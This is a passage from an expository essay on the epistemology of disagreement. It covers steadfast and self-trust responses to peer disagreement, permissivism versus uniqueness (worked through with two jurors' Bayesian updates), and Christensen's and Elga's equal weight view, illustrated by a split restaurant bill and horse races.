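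If the two men's hunches on yes-or-no questions like this one are equally reliable, they cancel out, as the two observations at the window did, and van Inwagen's confidence should fall to 50%. If van Inwagen's hunches were right 95% of the time and Lewis's 80%, and their errors were independent, van Inwagen could stay about 83% confident. Hanson allows that van Inwagen could justifiably disagree if he had an unusually powerful hunch, but adds that he could then tell Lewis how powerful it was, and Lewis should change his mind. In practice, Lewis might well have said that his own hunch was unusually powerful too.

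The author of *Reasonable Disagreement* replied that Lewis's disagreement is simply irrelevant to the question. If you add "and Lewis disagrees" to a metaphysical argument, it sits there as "an idle cog", because it neither supports nor undermines any of the other premises. (He also rejected the Bayesian model of belief that Hanson was relying on.)

He is right about the argument itself. But van Inwagen also needs to know how far to trust his own judgment of it. If a colleague tells a mathematician that her proof has a gap, she would be unwise to publish without checking, even though his remark is not part of the proof. Lewis's opinion is the same kind of higher-order evidence.

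Another commenter argued that van Inwagen need not treat his insight as a mere hunch. He can use his belief that free will is incompatible with determinism as a premise and infer that Lewis is mistaken. This would put him in the position of the colleague who correctly saw an empty quad, and it runs into the same difficulty. According to step 7, he cannot tell an insight from an error, so Lewis could reason the same way and be just as sure.

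### What still seems true

Other defenders of the steadfast view claim no special insight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Alvin Plantinga that uses a modest sense of "justified", in which doing the best you can is enough. After van Inwagen has heard Lewis out, incompatibilism still seems true to him. He is fallible, so he risks error whatever he does. Plantinga thinks that in this position you can do no better than to keep believing what seems true to you.

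Critics reply that other things also seem true to van Inwagen, including that Lewis is his peer and that Lewis disagrees. They compare his situation to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. One line still looks longer after you measure them, but you are no longer justified in believing that it is. They add that the options are not all equally risky. If 10,000 peers and superiors disagreed with you, your view might still seem true, but you would not be doing your best by sticking to it.

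The illusion is an imperfect comparison, because a ruler is much better than your eyes at comparing lengths, while a peer is only as good as you are. The example shows that a claim can still seem true after you have lost your justification for believing it, but not that one peer's disagreement is enough to take that justification away.

Whitaker (2020), in *The Epistemology of Disagreement: Hume, Kant, and the Current Debate*, gives these impressions more weight than the critics do. He thinks the sense that some evidence supports a conclusion is much like the sense of seeing something green, and that either can justify a belief until something defeats it. He worries about a long dispute with someone you recognize as your peer, because you may come to realize that everything would seem the same to you if you were the one who was mistaken. He calls this the Parity Problem. One of his solutions,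 inspired by Hume, is that practical considerations can justify keeping your view when the available evidence does not settle the question.

Michael Huemer instead proposes an *agent-centered* account of evidence, on which an experience is stronger evidence for you if it is your own. Van Inwagen's impression that determinism rules out free will would then be stronger evidence for him than Lewis's contrary impression, even after each had described his impression to the other. The usual reply, as in the dean case, is that Lewis's impression would likewise be stronger evidence for Lewis.

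Huemer could accept the symmetry and say that each man is rational to keep his own view, much as Early and Late were before they talked. But van Inwagen and Lewis each knew what the other thought, so Huemer still has to explain why an experience should count for more just because you are the one having it.

### Trusting yourself

Richard Foley, David Enoch and Ralph Wedgwood answer that you must reason from your own point of view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foley holds that you may deal with a disagreement by using the faculties and opinions you trust, even if they are the very ones the other person is challenging.

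Enoch argues that you cannot treat yourself as a mere "truthometer", a device with a certain probability of being right. You have to judge a peer's reliability by their track record as you see it, and you will count any answer you believe is false as a mistake. He concludes that you may trust yourself more than your peer when you disagree, unless you have a specific reason to doubt yourself, such as being drunk.

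This gives you less than it may seem to. Suppose that you and a peer have each answered 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and that you disagree about the next one. If you score it in your own favor, you have 91 right out of 101 and your peer has 90. If your errors are independent, those records give you about a 53% chance of being the one who is right when you disagree. Scoring ten disagreements in a row this way raises that chance to about 69%, even though nobody has checked any of the answers. Peter (2019) objects that using a peer's track record like this is misleading, because it neglects the possibility that the mistake was yours. *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide* also rejects Enoch's view as a general principle, but allows that a more modest version could survive for rare and unrealistic cases.

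Wedgwood argues in *The Moral Evil Demons* (2010) that if an act strikes you as cruel, you can go straight from that moral intuition to the belief that the act is wrong, without first checking how reliable your intuitions are. You cannot do this with another person's intuitions, or with your own past or future ones. You can only form a belief about what those intuitions are and reason from there. If Wedgwood learned that he would one day admire the police for torturing suspects, he would expect his moral sense to get worse, and would not think any better of torture now.

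Wedgwood thinks you may sometimes reason that a claim is probably true, that the other person denies it, and that they are therefore probably wrong. He calls it a travesty of his view to say that your opinion deserves extra weight because it is yours. The other person may reason in the same way about you, and each of you can regard the other as rational but mistaken. Wedgwood in effect answers yes to Feldman's second question.

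Wedgwood considers an argument by Allan Gibbard that trusting yourself commits you to trusting others. Gibbard reasons that there is nothing special about your beliefs being yours, and that you got many of them from other people while growing up. Wedgwood replies that children may have to believe what they are told, but adults can keep the beliefs they acquired that way without remaining so credulous.

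Wedgwood accepts, as a limit on his view, that if you regard someone as your peer in the third sense, as equally likely to be right when you disagree, you cannot rationally respond to a disagreement by concluding that you are more likely to be right. He thinks you will regard very few people as your peers in this sense. But van Inwagen's praise of Lewis suggests that van Inwagen did not expect to be right whenever they disagreed.

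Critics of self-trust also argue that you can have reasons to revise your view from your own point of view, since your own evidence shows that the other person is your peer and that they disagree. And if self-trust entitled you to keep your view against a peer, it is hard to see why it would not entitle a novice to do the same against an expert. A patient could look at an X-ray, think the bone looked fine, and dismiss the radiologist who saw a fracture.

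Wedgwood can avoid that result. He compares other people's opinions to litmus paper. When the paper turns red, you learn something about the liquid only because of what you already believe about litmus paper. The patient already believes that radiologists are much better at reading X-rays, so the patient should defer to them. But then the patient's beliefs about who is reliable settle the matter, rather than trust in their own impression. By the same reasoning, van Inwagen's high opinion of Lewis should have made him less sure about free will.

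## A divided jury: can the same evidence support opposite verdicts?

Clifford's ghost challenged van Inwagen to explain how the same evidence could make opposite beliefs rational. Many people think juries show that it can. Gideon Rosen wrote in 2001 that when a hard case divides a jury, "the mere fact of disagreement does not mean that someone is being unreasonable". *Permissivism* (Smith 2023) quotes this as a typical permissivist appeal to intuition. Juries are a good test because jurors hear the same witnesses, see the same photographs and must not look for other evidence.

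Jurors can agree about what happened and still vote differently. Suppose two jurors both have a credence of 0.9 that the accused is guilty, but one thinks 0.85 is enough to convict and the other requires 0.95. Nathan Ballantyne argues in *Is Epistemic Permissivism Intuitive* that even when jurors do disagree about the facts, our intuitions about such cases don't support permissivism. These stories usually describe the jurors as thoughtful and competent, so readers may be judging that they are generally rational people, any of whom could have made a mistake this time.

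### What uniqueness rules out

Uniqueness is the thesis that a body of evidence makes at most one attitude to a claim rational. If the attitudes are belief, disbelief and suspended judgment, everyone who has heard the same trial should take the same one towards the accused's guilt. If the attitudes are credences, everyone should have the same credence. Permissivism denies uniqueness, so it is true if even one body of evidence makes more than one attitude to a claim rational. A permissivist can therefore agree that 0.5 is the only rational credence that a fair coin will land heads.

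The version about belief can be true when the version about credence is false, and vice versa. If the evidence permitted any credence from 0.97 to 0.99, jurors could differ in their credences but should all believe that the accused is guilty. Conversely, if 0.8 were the only rational credence, a bold juror might believe that he is guilty while a cautious one suspended judgment.

Permissivists also differ in how much they permit. Christensen, in *Conciliation, Uniqueness and Rational Toxicity*, describes a moderate version in which the same evidence can permit both belief and suspension of judgment, but never both belief and disbelief. Tokhadze (2022), in *Extreme Permissivism Revisited*, argues against the stronger version, in which one juror can rationally believe that the accused did it while another rationally believes that he did not. The moderate version is enough to explain many split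 juries, since a juror can vote "not guilty" without believing that the accused is innocent.

Kelly named a further distinction, between *interpersonal* and *intrapersonal* permissivism. On the interpersonal view, two people with the same evidence can rationally differ, even if each has only one rational option. On the intrapersonal view, a single juror could rationally go either way. Most permissivists who appeal to different ways of weighing evidence defend only the interpersonal view. Jackson (2019) defends the intrapersonal view in *In Defense of Intrapersonal Permissivism*, arguing that the gap between the two is small, partly because one person can find the virtues of rival theories impossible to rank. Suppose one theory of the crime is simpler and another explains more of the details, and you can't say which is better. If they were exactly tied, any small improvement to the first should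 settle the matter. Often it doesn't, which suggests that they weren't exactly tied.

### Two jurors

Ruth begins a trial with a credence of 0.5 that the accused is guilty, and Omar begins with 0.1. They then hear evidence that they agree is four times as likely if the accused is guilty as if he is innocent.

To update on it, each converts their starting credence to odds, the chance of guilt divided by the chance of innocence. Ruth's odds are 1 to 1 and Omar's are 1 to 9. They multiply the first number by four, which gives 4 to 1 and 4 to 9. Ruth's credence is now 4/5, or 0.80, and Omar's is 4/13, or about 0.31. Neither has made a mistake in the calculation, but Ruth thinks the defendant probably did it and Omar thinks he probably did not.

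The table shows what would happen if they heard further independent pieces of evidence, each of the same strength.

| Pieces of evidence | Ruth | Omar | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The first piece of evidence drives them further apart. After that they converge, and with enough evidence their starting points would hardly matter, but a trial may end before then. If both would convict at 0.95, Ruth votes to convict after three pieces of evidence and Omar does not, while after four they both do.

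So both jurors can be rational only if both of their starting points were rational. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* lists three things a defender of uniqueness can say about such a pair. The jurors may have different evidence. The evidence may support a single imprecise attitude, such as the whole range from 0.31 to 0.80, in which case both jurors are more definite than they should be. Or one of them may have made a mistake.

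Alvin Goldman made the first suggestion about juries, that jurors bring a lifetime of other evidence into the courtroom. Someone who was once mistakenly identified knows something about eyewitnesses that the other jurors may not. In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) accepts that this explains some disagreements but doubts that it explains them all. When paleontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, the relevant evidence is in books and papers they have all read. They have shopped at different grocery stores, but if that counted as relevant evidence, we could hardly ever say that a paleontologist knows more about dinosaurs than a philosopher does. Her reply works better for paleontologists than for jurors, whose experience of people often bears on whether a witness is lying.

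Whether one of the starting points is a mistake depends on what the jurors knew. Suppose someone stole money from a safe, and ten people, including the accused, had the code. If nothing else distinguishes them, Omar's 0.1 is right. Ruth can't defend 0.5 by saying that the accused either did it or didn't, because the same is true of the other nine, and the ten probabilities would then add up to 5 instead of 1. But suppose nobody knows how many people had the code. Ruth thinks that people keep such codes to themselves, and Omar thinks that people share them. It is much less obvious in this case that only one guess is rational.

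Subjective Bayesians think any starting credences are rational as long as they obey the laws of probability and the person updates them correctly. On this view Ruth and Omar are both rational, but so is almost anyone. Christensen points out that the view would let our present evidence rationally support the belief that Elvis is alive. He describes a more sensible version that excludes wildly unreasonable starting points but still allows more than one. At the other extreme, Robert Aumann assumed in a theorem about disagreement that rational people all share one starting point.

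Both jurors easily meet the loose standard of rationality. They can also both meet the true-reasons standard, since the witnesses did give the testimony, and a starting credence of 0.1 is neither true nor false. Whether both can meet the correct-support standard depends on whether uniqueness is true.

### White's arguments for uniqueness

According to Smith, the current debate began with a 2005 essay by Roger White. One of White's arguments is that a belief is rational only if the evidence supports it, and that the same evidence can't support both guilt and innocence because whatever counts for one counts against the other.

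The case of Ruth and Omar shows a gap in White's argument. The evidence supported guilt equally strongly for both of them, but for Omar it raised the probability of guilt without making guilt likely. Even if White is right that the direction and strength of evidence are the same for everyone, Ruth and Omar could still end up with opposite beliefs. To rule that out, he would need to show that evidence also determines how confident they should be at the start.

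In his best-known argument, you know nothing about a case and take one of two pills at random. One pill would make you believe that the accused is guilty, and the other that he is innocent. You end up believing that he is guilty. If you remember how you got this belief, you should give it up, because innocence is just as likely.

Now suppose you sit through the trial and conclude that the evidence permits either belief. You reason your way to "guilty", but you think you could have reasoned just as well to "innocent". White argues that you are no better off than the person who took the pill. You too have to admit that innocence is just as likely as guilt, and you can't coherently admit this while believing that the accused is guilty. If permissivism were true, then, taking a pill would seem to be as good a way to reach a verdict as sitting through the trial.

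The comparison is exact if all you know about your reasoning is that it was rational and equally likely to lead to either verdict. You then had a 50% chance of reaching the true verdict, whichever it is.

In another of White's cases, you have applied to study philosophy at Oxford and Harvard. You have no opinion about whether there is a real distinction between statements that are true because of what words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true because of how the world is. You know that Oxford would lead you to accept the distinction and Harvard would lead you to reject it, and that either belief would be rational on the same evidence. Then you learn that Oxford has accepted you and Harvard has not. If you should trust your better-informed future self, you should immediately start believing in the distinction, which is absurd.

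### Different standards

Schoenfield replies that besides knowing your reasoning is rational, you expect it to lead you to the truth. She calls your way of getting from evidence to beliefs your *epistemic standards*. For a Bayesian, these are the credences you start from. She thinks that more than one set of standards can be rational, and that what is rational for you to believe depends on which set you have.

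This gives you a reason to refuse White's pill, however it works. If it changed your belief but not your standards, you would probably end up with a belief that your own standards count against. If it changed your standards as well, you would be replacing them with ones you now think are less reliable. Either way, you should expect to do better by weighing the evidence.

Suppose we score a credence in guilt by its squared distance from the truth, counting guilt as 1 and innocence as 0, so that lower scores are better. Ruth's credence is 0.80 and Omar's is 0.31. Calculated from Ruth's credence, her expected score is 0.16 and Omar's is 0.40. Calculated from Omar's credence, his expected score is 0.21 and hers is 0.45. Each can therefore think the other rational and still expect to be the more accurate of the two.

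However, anyone who scores other credences by their own will get the same favorable result, including someone who got their credence from a pill. The calculation shows only that Ruth's belief doesn't look arbitrary to her, not that it isn't arbitrary. Schoenfield accepts that Ruth has no independent reason to trust her standards. But she adds that defenders of uniqueness are no better off, since they can't show that their standards are the uniquely rational ones without relying on those standards. She even says that people whose standards happen to lead to the truth are lucky.

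In the Oxford case, Schoenfield says you should trust your future self only if you will still have your current standards. Oxford will change them, so the letter gives you no reason to believe anything yet. Once you have been to Oxford, though, you can keep the belief it gave you. She admits that this sounds strange. On her view, you should refuse a pill that would replace your standards with other rational ones, but you needn't worry if you learn that you have already taken it.

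Smith raises two objections. The first comes from Christensen, who notes that if Ruth and Omar have the same evidence and both respond rationally, Ruth must think she has some way of being accurate beyond responding rationally to evidence. He finds this odd, though he thinks most permissivists can't avoid it. The second is that Ruth could never rationally question her own standards, because she would always be judging them by those same standards. Yet people can be wrong about how to weigh evidence, as about anything else.

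### How much can the evidence permit?

Kelly, in *Online Papers*, describes his opponents as claiming that evidence *always* singles out one rational attitude, for any agent. That claim would be false if the evidence in a single trial permitted credences of both 0.80 and 0.81, and it is hard to believe that evidence never leaves any latitude. Smith asks whether there is a single rational credence that a flock of crows is within a kilometer of you. Schoenfield makes a similar point about belief. If uniqueness is true, there is an exact number of black ravens you have to see before you may believe that all ravens are black, and she doubts that being rational could enable anyone to find that number.

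Defenders of uniqueness can reply that the rational attitude is often a range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, but then they need exact endpoints. They could also say that an exact number exists although nobody can find it, which is consistent but not very attractive.

Tiny differences would refute uniqueness without showing that Ruth and Omar, who are 0.49 apart, can both be rational. Kelly suggests that larger differences could come from how people balance two goals William James described, believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. These goals conflict, because you could avoid all error by believing nothing, but you would then believe no truths. Kelly thinks there is more than one rational way to balance them.

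Suppose one juror thinks a false belief is twice as bad as a true belief is good. She should then believe a claim whenever her credence in it is above 2/3. Another juror thinks a false belief is nine times as bad as a true one is good, so his threshold is 0.9. If both have a credence of 0.8 that the accused is guilty, she believes it and he suspends judgment, but neither has any reason to believe that the accused is innocent. On this simple model, James's two goals support only the moderate version of permissivism, because opposite beliefs would still require different credences.

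Large differences cause problems of their own. Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, argues that permissivists have a special problem relating a person's credences to their opinions about which credences are rational. As Smith explains, the problem arises at the edge of the permitted range. Suppose the evidence permits anything from 0.3 to 0.8, and a juror at 0.8 isn't sure exactly where the range ends. The juror should be more confident that 0.75 is rational than that 0.8 is, so it seems odd to stay at 0.8. If that rules out 0.8, there is a new edge just below it and the problem starts again. Ruth has a partial answer, because given where she started, 0.80 is the only credence she can reach without miscalculating. A permissivist who thinks one juror may pick any number in the range can't give this answer.

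*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* raises a different objection, that permissivists have only offered examples and can't explain why some cases are permissive, or how permissive they are. If the evidence allows credences of 0.31 and 0.80, why not 0.05? The subjective Bayesian has an answer, but it also counts the Elvis believer as rational. The objection is fair, but defenders of uniqueness have to explain why the right credence is 0.31 and not 0.32. Schoenfield thinks they will have to accept that a great many such facts have no explanation.

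Sinan Dogramaci and Sophie Horowitz defend uniqueness by asking why we call people rational. As Smith reports it, they answer that we do this to encourage each other to use the same reliable rules, so that we can safely rely on what other people tell us. This works best if there is only one set of rules. Smith replies that our practice may not be the best possible one, and that a community whose members reason in different ways is less likely to go wrong all at once. In a talk, *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, Schoenfield said that arguments of this kind had reached an impasse, and that on some views the dispute is close to merely verbal.

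### Ten people in a room

Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec published an example in 2019 that doesn't require anyone to think their own standards are special. Ten people have the same evidence but different methods of reasoning about it. They consider a long series of hypotheses. Each time, nine of them reach one answer and the tenth reaches the opposite one, and the nine are always right. Nobody can predict who will dissent, and over time everyone dissents equally often. So each person is right 90% of the time.

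Titelbaum and Kopec think that each person, before hearing from the others, can rationally believe the answer their own method gives. The odd one out then rationally believes the opposite of everyone else, on the same evidence. This also answers White, because a belief from a method that is right 90% of the time isn't like a belief from a random pill, even if you learned that method rather than another partly by accident.

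A defender of uniqueness could deny that reliability is enough to make a method rational, or that people have such methods. They could also reply that the ten don't have quite the same evidence once they have finished reasoning. Each knows what answer their own method gave, and given the track record, that is strong evidence about the correct answer. The one who reached a different answer would then be like Early, who had heard a different forecast.

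Smith thinks the example leaves White's problem in place once people compare answers. Suppose you tell one other person in the room your answer, and they disagree. Exactly one of the ten is wrong, so it must be one of you two, and your chance of being right falls from 90% to 50%. If a second person also disagrees with you, you are certainly the one who is wrong. You were rational to believe your answer before anyone spoke, but you can't rationally keep believing it because the other person's method is also a good one.

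Smith generalizes from cases like this to a view she calls *unacknowledged permissivism*. On this view, the same evidence can make opposite beliefs rational, but you can't rationally hold one of them while judging that the other is just as rational on your evidence. Someone outside the dispute, who has different evidence, can still recognize that both sides are rational. If she is right, the answer to Feldman's first question can be yes while the answer to his second is no. Laura Callahan suggests how the second answer might also be yes. She argues that when the evidence is murky, you can give yourself a reason to be a more cautious or more trusting thinker by committing yourself to being one. This depends on whether choosing a way of thinking can make it rational, which seems doubtful for a juror who simply resolves to trust the police.

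### Does conciliation depend on uniqueness?

Uniqueness provides a short argument for conciliation. If Ruth and Omar have different credences based on the same evidence, and only one credence is rational, at least one of them has made a mistake. If they are equally likely to respond well to the evidence, neither can assume that the mistake is the other's, so both should be less confident. Permissivism seems to undermine the first step, because their disagreement would no longer show that either of them had made a mistake.

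Christensen thinks conciliationists don't need that step. He distinguishes *rationality-peers*, who are equally likely to respond rationally to their evidence, from *accuracy-peers*, who are equally likely to be right. A thermometer's reading can give you a reason to change your mind about the temperature, even though the thermometer isn't rational.

In Christensen's example, Bruno and Callie are detectives with long and equally good records. They nearly always agree, and when they have been confident of different suspects, each has been right as often as the other. They study the same file and again come to different conclusions. Callie suggests that one of them must have reasoned badly, but an oracle tells them that uniqueness is false and that both conclusions were perfectly rational. Christensen thinks Bruno may still have to become less confident. Bruno has learned that his belief is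 rational, but given his record against Callie, he still has no more than an even chance of being right.

He concedes that this doesn't show that everyone must conciliate. If subjective Bayesianism is true, Bruno must do so only because his starting credences give weight to such records, and someone else's might not. But on the more sensible version, every rational starting point might give weight to the records of accuracy-peers, just as every rational starting point would lower your confidence if you learned that someone had planted the evidence. Everyone would then have to conciliate even though uniqueness was false.

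Schoenfield disagrees. In her view, you should lose confidence if, setting aside your reasoning about the question, you would expect a significant chance that your belief is *irrational*, not merely that it is *false*. She imagines a perfectly rational man who sits alone in a cave and concludes that God exists, while recognizing that the evidence also permits atheism. If he sets his reasoning aside, he has no grounds for expecting to have picked the true view. A rule requiring him to give up his belief for this reason would require the same in every permissive case, whether or not anyone disagreed. So she thinks a permissivist has to reject the rule.

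Her argument depends on the man in the cave having no track record, but the people in Titelbaum and Kopec's room have one. Without looking at their reasoning about the latest hypothesis, they can expect to be right 90% of the time, so under the rule they can keep their beliefs until someone disagrees. If the room is a permissive case, the rule Schoenfield rejects is compatible with permissivism. The rule would still threaten beliefs about God, where nobody can check the answers.

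Ruth and Omar are somewhere in between. If Ruth already knew that Omar started at 0.1 and agreed with her about the evidence, she could have worked out that he would end at 0.31 before he spoke, so she would learn nothing new about the accused from hearing it. Evidence about starting points might still sway her. If jurors who start at 0.1 have tended to be more accurate than jurors who start at 0.5, she should take Omar's doubts seriously, however rational her own starting point was. But such evidence is hard to get, because jurors rarely find out whether they were right.

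A peer's disagreement can also reveal an ordinary mistake in a permissive case. Suppose a third juror, Lena, also starts at 0.1 and agrees about the strength of the evidence, but ends at 0.40 because she multiplied her credence by four instead of her odds. Her answer lies between Omar's and Ruth's, so someone could rationally have held it, but Lena could not have reached it from 0.1 without an error. If Omar knows that he and Lena started with the same credence, he can infer from the difference between 0.31 and 0.40 that one of them made a mistake.

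Some disagreements are also wider than the range of views the evidence permits. Christensen notes that on moderate permissivism, two philosophers who believe opposite things on the same evidence can't both be rational, so their disagreement still gives each a reason for doubt. Walker, in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, likewise argues that in many philosophical disputes permissivism can't show that all sides are faultless.

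Christensen's last case involves two meteorologists with equally good records. Dinah has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain tomorrow, and Ella, with the same data, has 0.6. The data permit any credence from 0.35 to 0.45, so Dinah is within the range and Ella has made a mistake. Neither knows exactly where the range ends. Dinah can't dismiss Ella's forecast without relying on her own reading of the data, which is what they disagree about, so Christensen thinks she should move to about 0.5. A credence of 0.5 is higher than the weather data alone would permit, and he accepts that rational ideals can conflict in this way.

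## Splitting a restaurant bill: equal weight, and where it seems to fail

Ruth and Omar could both have reasoned well about the accused, but if two people divide the same bill and get different answers, at least one of them has made a mistake. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, uses a case like this to argue that you should often move a long way towards a peer's view.

Five friends have finished dinner and can all see the bill. They agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. You and one of your friends each work out the shares in your head. You are highly confident that each person owes $43, and she is just as confident that each owes $45. The two of you have divided many bills this way and usually agree. When you have disagreed, she has been right as often as you have. Neither of you is more tired or has drunk more than the other, and neither felt more or less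 sure than usual.

Christensen thinks that until someone checks the calculation on a phone, you should be roughly as confident that the answer is $45 as that it is $43.

### What the track record tells you

Your past disagreements can make this more precise. Suppose you and your friend, like the homework partners Danny and Janice, have each been right in 40% of your disagreements. Before looking at tonight's bill, you would have said that if the two of you disagreed, your answer would have a 40% chance of being right. Now you do disagree, and you have learned nothing else that favors either of you. So your credence should be 0.4 in $43 and 0.4 in $45, with the remaining 0.2 spread over all other amounts.

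Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines the equal weight view in much the same way. When you learn that someone disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the confidence you had beforehand that you would be right in a disagreement of that kind. You find this prior confidence by setting aside your reasoning about the disputed question and asking what everything else you know implies about who is right. "Beforehand" therefore need not mean earlier in time, since you may have settled the question years before you met the other person.

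The definition also covers people who are not peers. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you expect to be right in 80% of your disagreements on hot days, then you should be 80% confident that you are right when you disagree on a hot day.

Splitting the difference by averaging your credences gives slightly different numbers. Suppose you began with a credence of 0.9 in $43 and 0.05 in $45, and your friend began with the reverse. Averaging gives 0.475 for each answer and leaves only 0.05 for all the others. That is too low, because when the two of you have disagreed in the past, you were both wrong a fifth of the time. The disagreement is a reason to doubt both answers, but averaging only shifts credence between them. Averaging also has technical faults, so a track record is a better guide when you have one.

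On either method, you divide your confidence between the two answers, like the couple who disagreed about their holiday. You don't average the amounts and settle on $44. Neither of you calculated that figure, so it gets only part of the credence left over for all the other amounts.

### Why your own answer gets no bonus

Christensen argues that when your friend's answer differs from yours, the difference is evidence that she made a mistake, but equally evidence that you did. He compares two watches of the same make, both a year old and both reliable so far. If yours shows 4:10 and your friend's shows 4:20, the discrepancy counts equally against both watches, regardless of which one is yours.

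You can go over the steps of a calculation and feel how convincing they are, which you can't do with a watch. Christensen replies that this gives you no extra reason to favor your own answer, because you had already allowed for it. Before you looked at the bill, you knew that if you ended up disagreeing, each of you would have a convincing calculation in mind, and you still thought you would be equally likely to be wrong.

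He also argues for an even split by considering someone slightly more reliable than you. Two doctors examine a patient whose symptoms fit only two illnesses. You have a credence of 0.65 in the first illness and 0.35 in the second, and your colleague's credences are the other way round. If you know she tends to be slightly more reliable than you, you should treat the patient for the second illness, which means moving more than halfway towards her credences. It would be strange if you had to move more than halfway for someone slightly more reliable than you but could stay well short of halfway for an equal.

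### Independence

Under Independence, you may not judge your friend's answer by your own disputed reasoning, so you can't dismiss it by saying "each share is $43, she said $45, so she slipped". If you could, you would never have to change your mind. Christensen adds that you should move towards her view if, with that reasoning set aside, a mistake of yours would explain the disagreement as well as a mistake of hers.

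The reasoning it blocks is circular. Your friend's answer gives you reason to doubt your calculation, and you would be using that calculation to remove the doubt. She could do the same with hers, and you would both end up certain that the other had made a mistake.

Independence still leaves you many reasons to discount an opinion. You can point out that your friend has had more wine, or that you did the sum twice and she did it once. You can hold firm against a child who is just learning arithmetic. If a friend is sure that her son is the best violinist in his school, you can discount her opinion because parents tend to overrate their children, which you can know without deciding how well he plays.

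The principle is hard to state exactly. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Christensen says he has tried hard and still has no formulation he is happy with. Part of the trouble is that you have to do some thinking to judge how reliable your thinking is. You can do this when you doubt only one calculation, because you can still trust your memory of how past disagreements turned out. If you had reason to doubt all of your thinking at once, you would have nothing left to rely on.

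### When your sum was correct

Suppose the bill was $179. The tip brings it to $214.80, so each share is $42.96, or about $43. You were right, and your friend had added 25% by mistake. Before you compared answers, her belief met only the loose standard, while yours met all three.

It is less clear what the strict standards require of you afterwards. The bill and the agreed tip still entail that each share is about $43, whatever your friend says, so you could argue that your evidence supports $43 as strongly as before. Christensen replies that the same argument would apply if you were dining with 17 experts at mental arithmetic who all got $45. Someone with ordinary arithmetic skills who ignored all 17 would be grossly irrational, even if he happened to be right.

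Agreement between two people, not just among 17 experts, can be strong evidence. If each diner is right 90% of the time, and mistakes are independent and spread evenly over ten wrong amounts, then when two friends both get $45, that amount is about 99% likely to be correct.

Christensen admits it is odd that your friend's answer counts as evidence against a truth of arithmetic. Someone who knew that they calculated perfectly could ignore her, but you know that you sometimes make mistakes, and you can't tell by looking inward whether this is one of those times. He thinks that if you hold firm anyway, you no longer *know* that each share is $43, even though your belief is true. If he is right, under a true-reasons standard that requires reasons to be known, you can no longer use your answer as a reason for anything else, such as handing over $43.

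Whether your belief still passes the correct-support standard depends on how much weight your friend's answer has relative to the figures on the bill. If you held firm, you would usually fail the loose standard, for the same reason as in the window example.

### Elga's argument from the horse races

Elga argues against favoring your own answer. Suppose you and a friend watch a close race between two horses. Beforehand, you think that if you disagree about the winner, each of you is equally likely to be wrong. After the race, you are confident that Horse A won, and she is equally confident that Horse B did. If you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right, you would have some evidence that you are the better judge of races, since you probably got this one right and she probably got it wrong. Elga thinks this is absurd, because all you have learned is that your friend disagrees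 with you.

The absurdity grows if you disagree repeatedly, as it did when you scored a peer's record in your own favor. Say you disagree about 20 races and never learn the results. If you are 70% confident about each one, and the races are independent, you should expect to have been right about 14 of them and be about 95% confident that you were right more often than she was. You could then conclude that you are the better judge without checking any results, and she could use the same reasoning to conclude that she is.

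Elga compares this to testing your color vision by looking at a red wall, concluding that it is red, and noting that your eyes got it right. After enough walls, you would have an impressive record, but only because you had used your color vision to check itself.

A steadfast person can't consistently avoid the conclusion by staying 70% confident about each race while refusing to infer anything about who is the better judge. If they are 70% confident that they are right in each of the 20 disagreements, they should expect to have been right in 14 of them, not the 10 they would expect if the two judges were equally good.

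Another reply is that only someone who actually judged the races well may hold firm. Elga answers that even if you judged far better than your friend, comparing your lists gives you no evidence that you did.

His argument is directed at people who start by counting someone as an equal and then rate themselves higher when that person disagrees. It doesn't affect people who already had grounds for thinking they would be right in 70% of disagreements. The equal weight view allows them to be 70% confident that they are right, and they learn nothing new about their ability from the disagreement.

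### What people do with another person's estimate

Psychologists have studied how far people actually move towards someone else's estimate when it differs from their own. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked people to estimate quantities such as the dates of historical events, then showed them another person's estimate and let them revise their own. People typically moved only about 30% of the way towards the other estimate. In *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009), Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found that people often chose one of the two estimates instead of combining them. Most participants would have been more accurate if they had always taken the average.

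Averaging does well because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Suppose an event took place in 1648, and you guess 1600 while someone else guesses 1680. You are 48 years out and they are 32 years out, but the average, 1640, is only 8 years out. If you move only 30% of the way toward their guess, you end at 1624, which is 24 years out. When both guesses fall on the same side of the truth, the error of the average equals the average of the two errors. So if you can't tell whose guess is better, averaging is as accurate in the long run as keeping your own guess when both fall on the same side, and more accurate when they fall on opposite sides.

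These people were averaging the quantity itself, which would be a mistake with the restaurant bill. Guesses about dates tend to scatter around the truth, so a point between two guesses is often closer to it than either. But when two people do a sum and disagree, one of them is usually exactly right. The experiments suggest that people give too little weight to each other's estimates, but they don't show that your credence in $43 should fall to 0.4.

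Things other than reliability also influence people. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) studied a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a badge to a reply that changes it. Replies were more likely to earn a badge if they conceded a point or showed empathy, and less likely if they attacked the poster's assumptions. On the equal weight view, a friendly tone should move you only if friendly people are more likely to be right.

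### A share larger than the whole bill

Suppose your friend says that each of you owes $450. The whole table owes less than half of that, and almost everyone agrees that you can ignore her answer. But your reason for ignoring it seems to be that a share can't be larger than the total, which is also your reason for believing that the answer isn't $450. If Independence forbids you to use that reason, it gives the wrong result.

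Christensen thinks you have another reason to discount your friend's answer. Checking that a share is smaller than the total is much more reliable than dividing in your head. Your friend almost certainly hasn't done this check, since it would have led her to throw out her answer, just as you would have thrown out yours if it had been larger than the total. Your belief therefore rests on a more reliable kind of reasoning than hers, and you can rely on that fact without assuming that your reasoning gave the right result this time.

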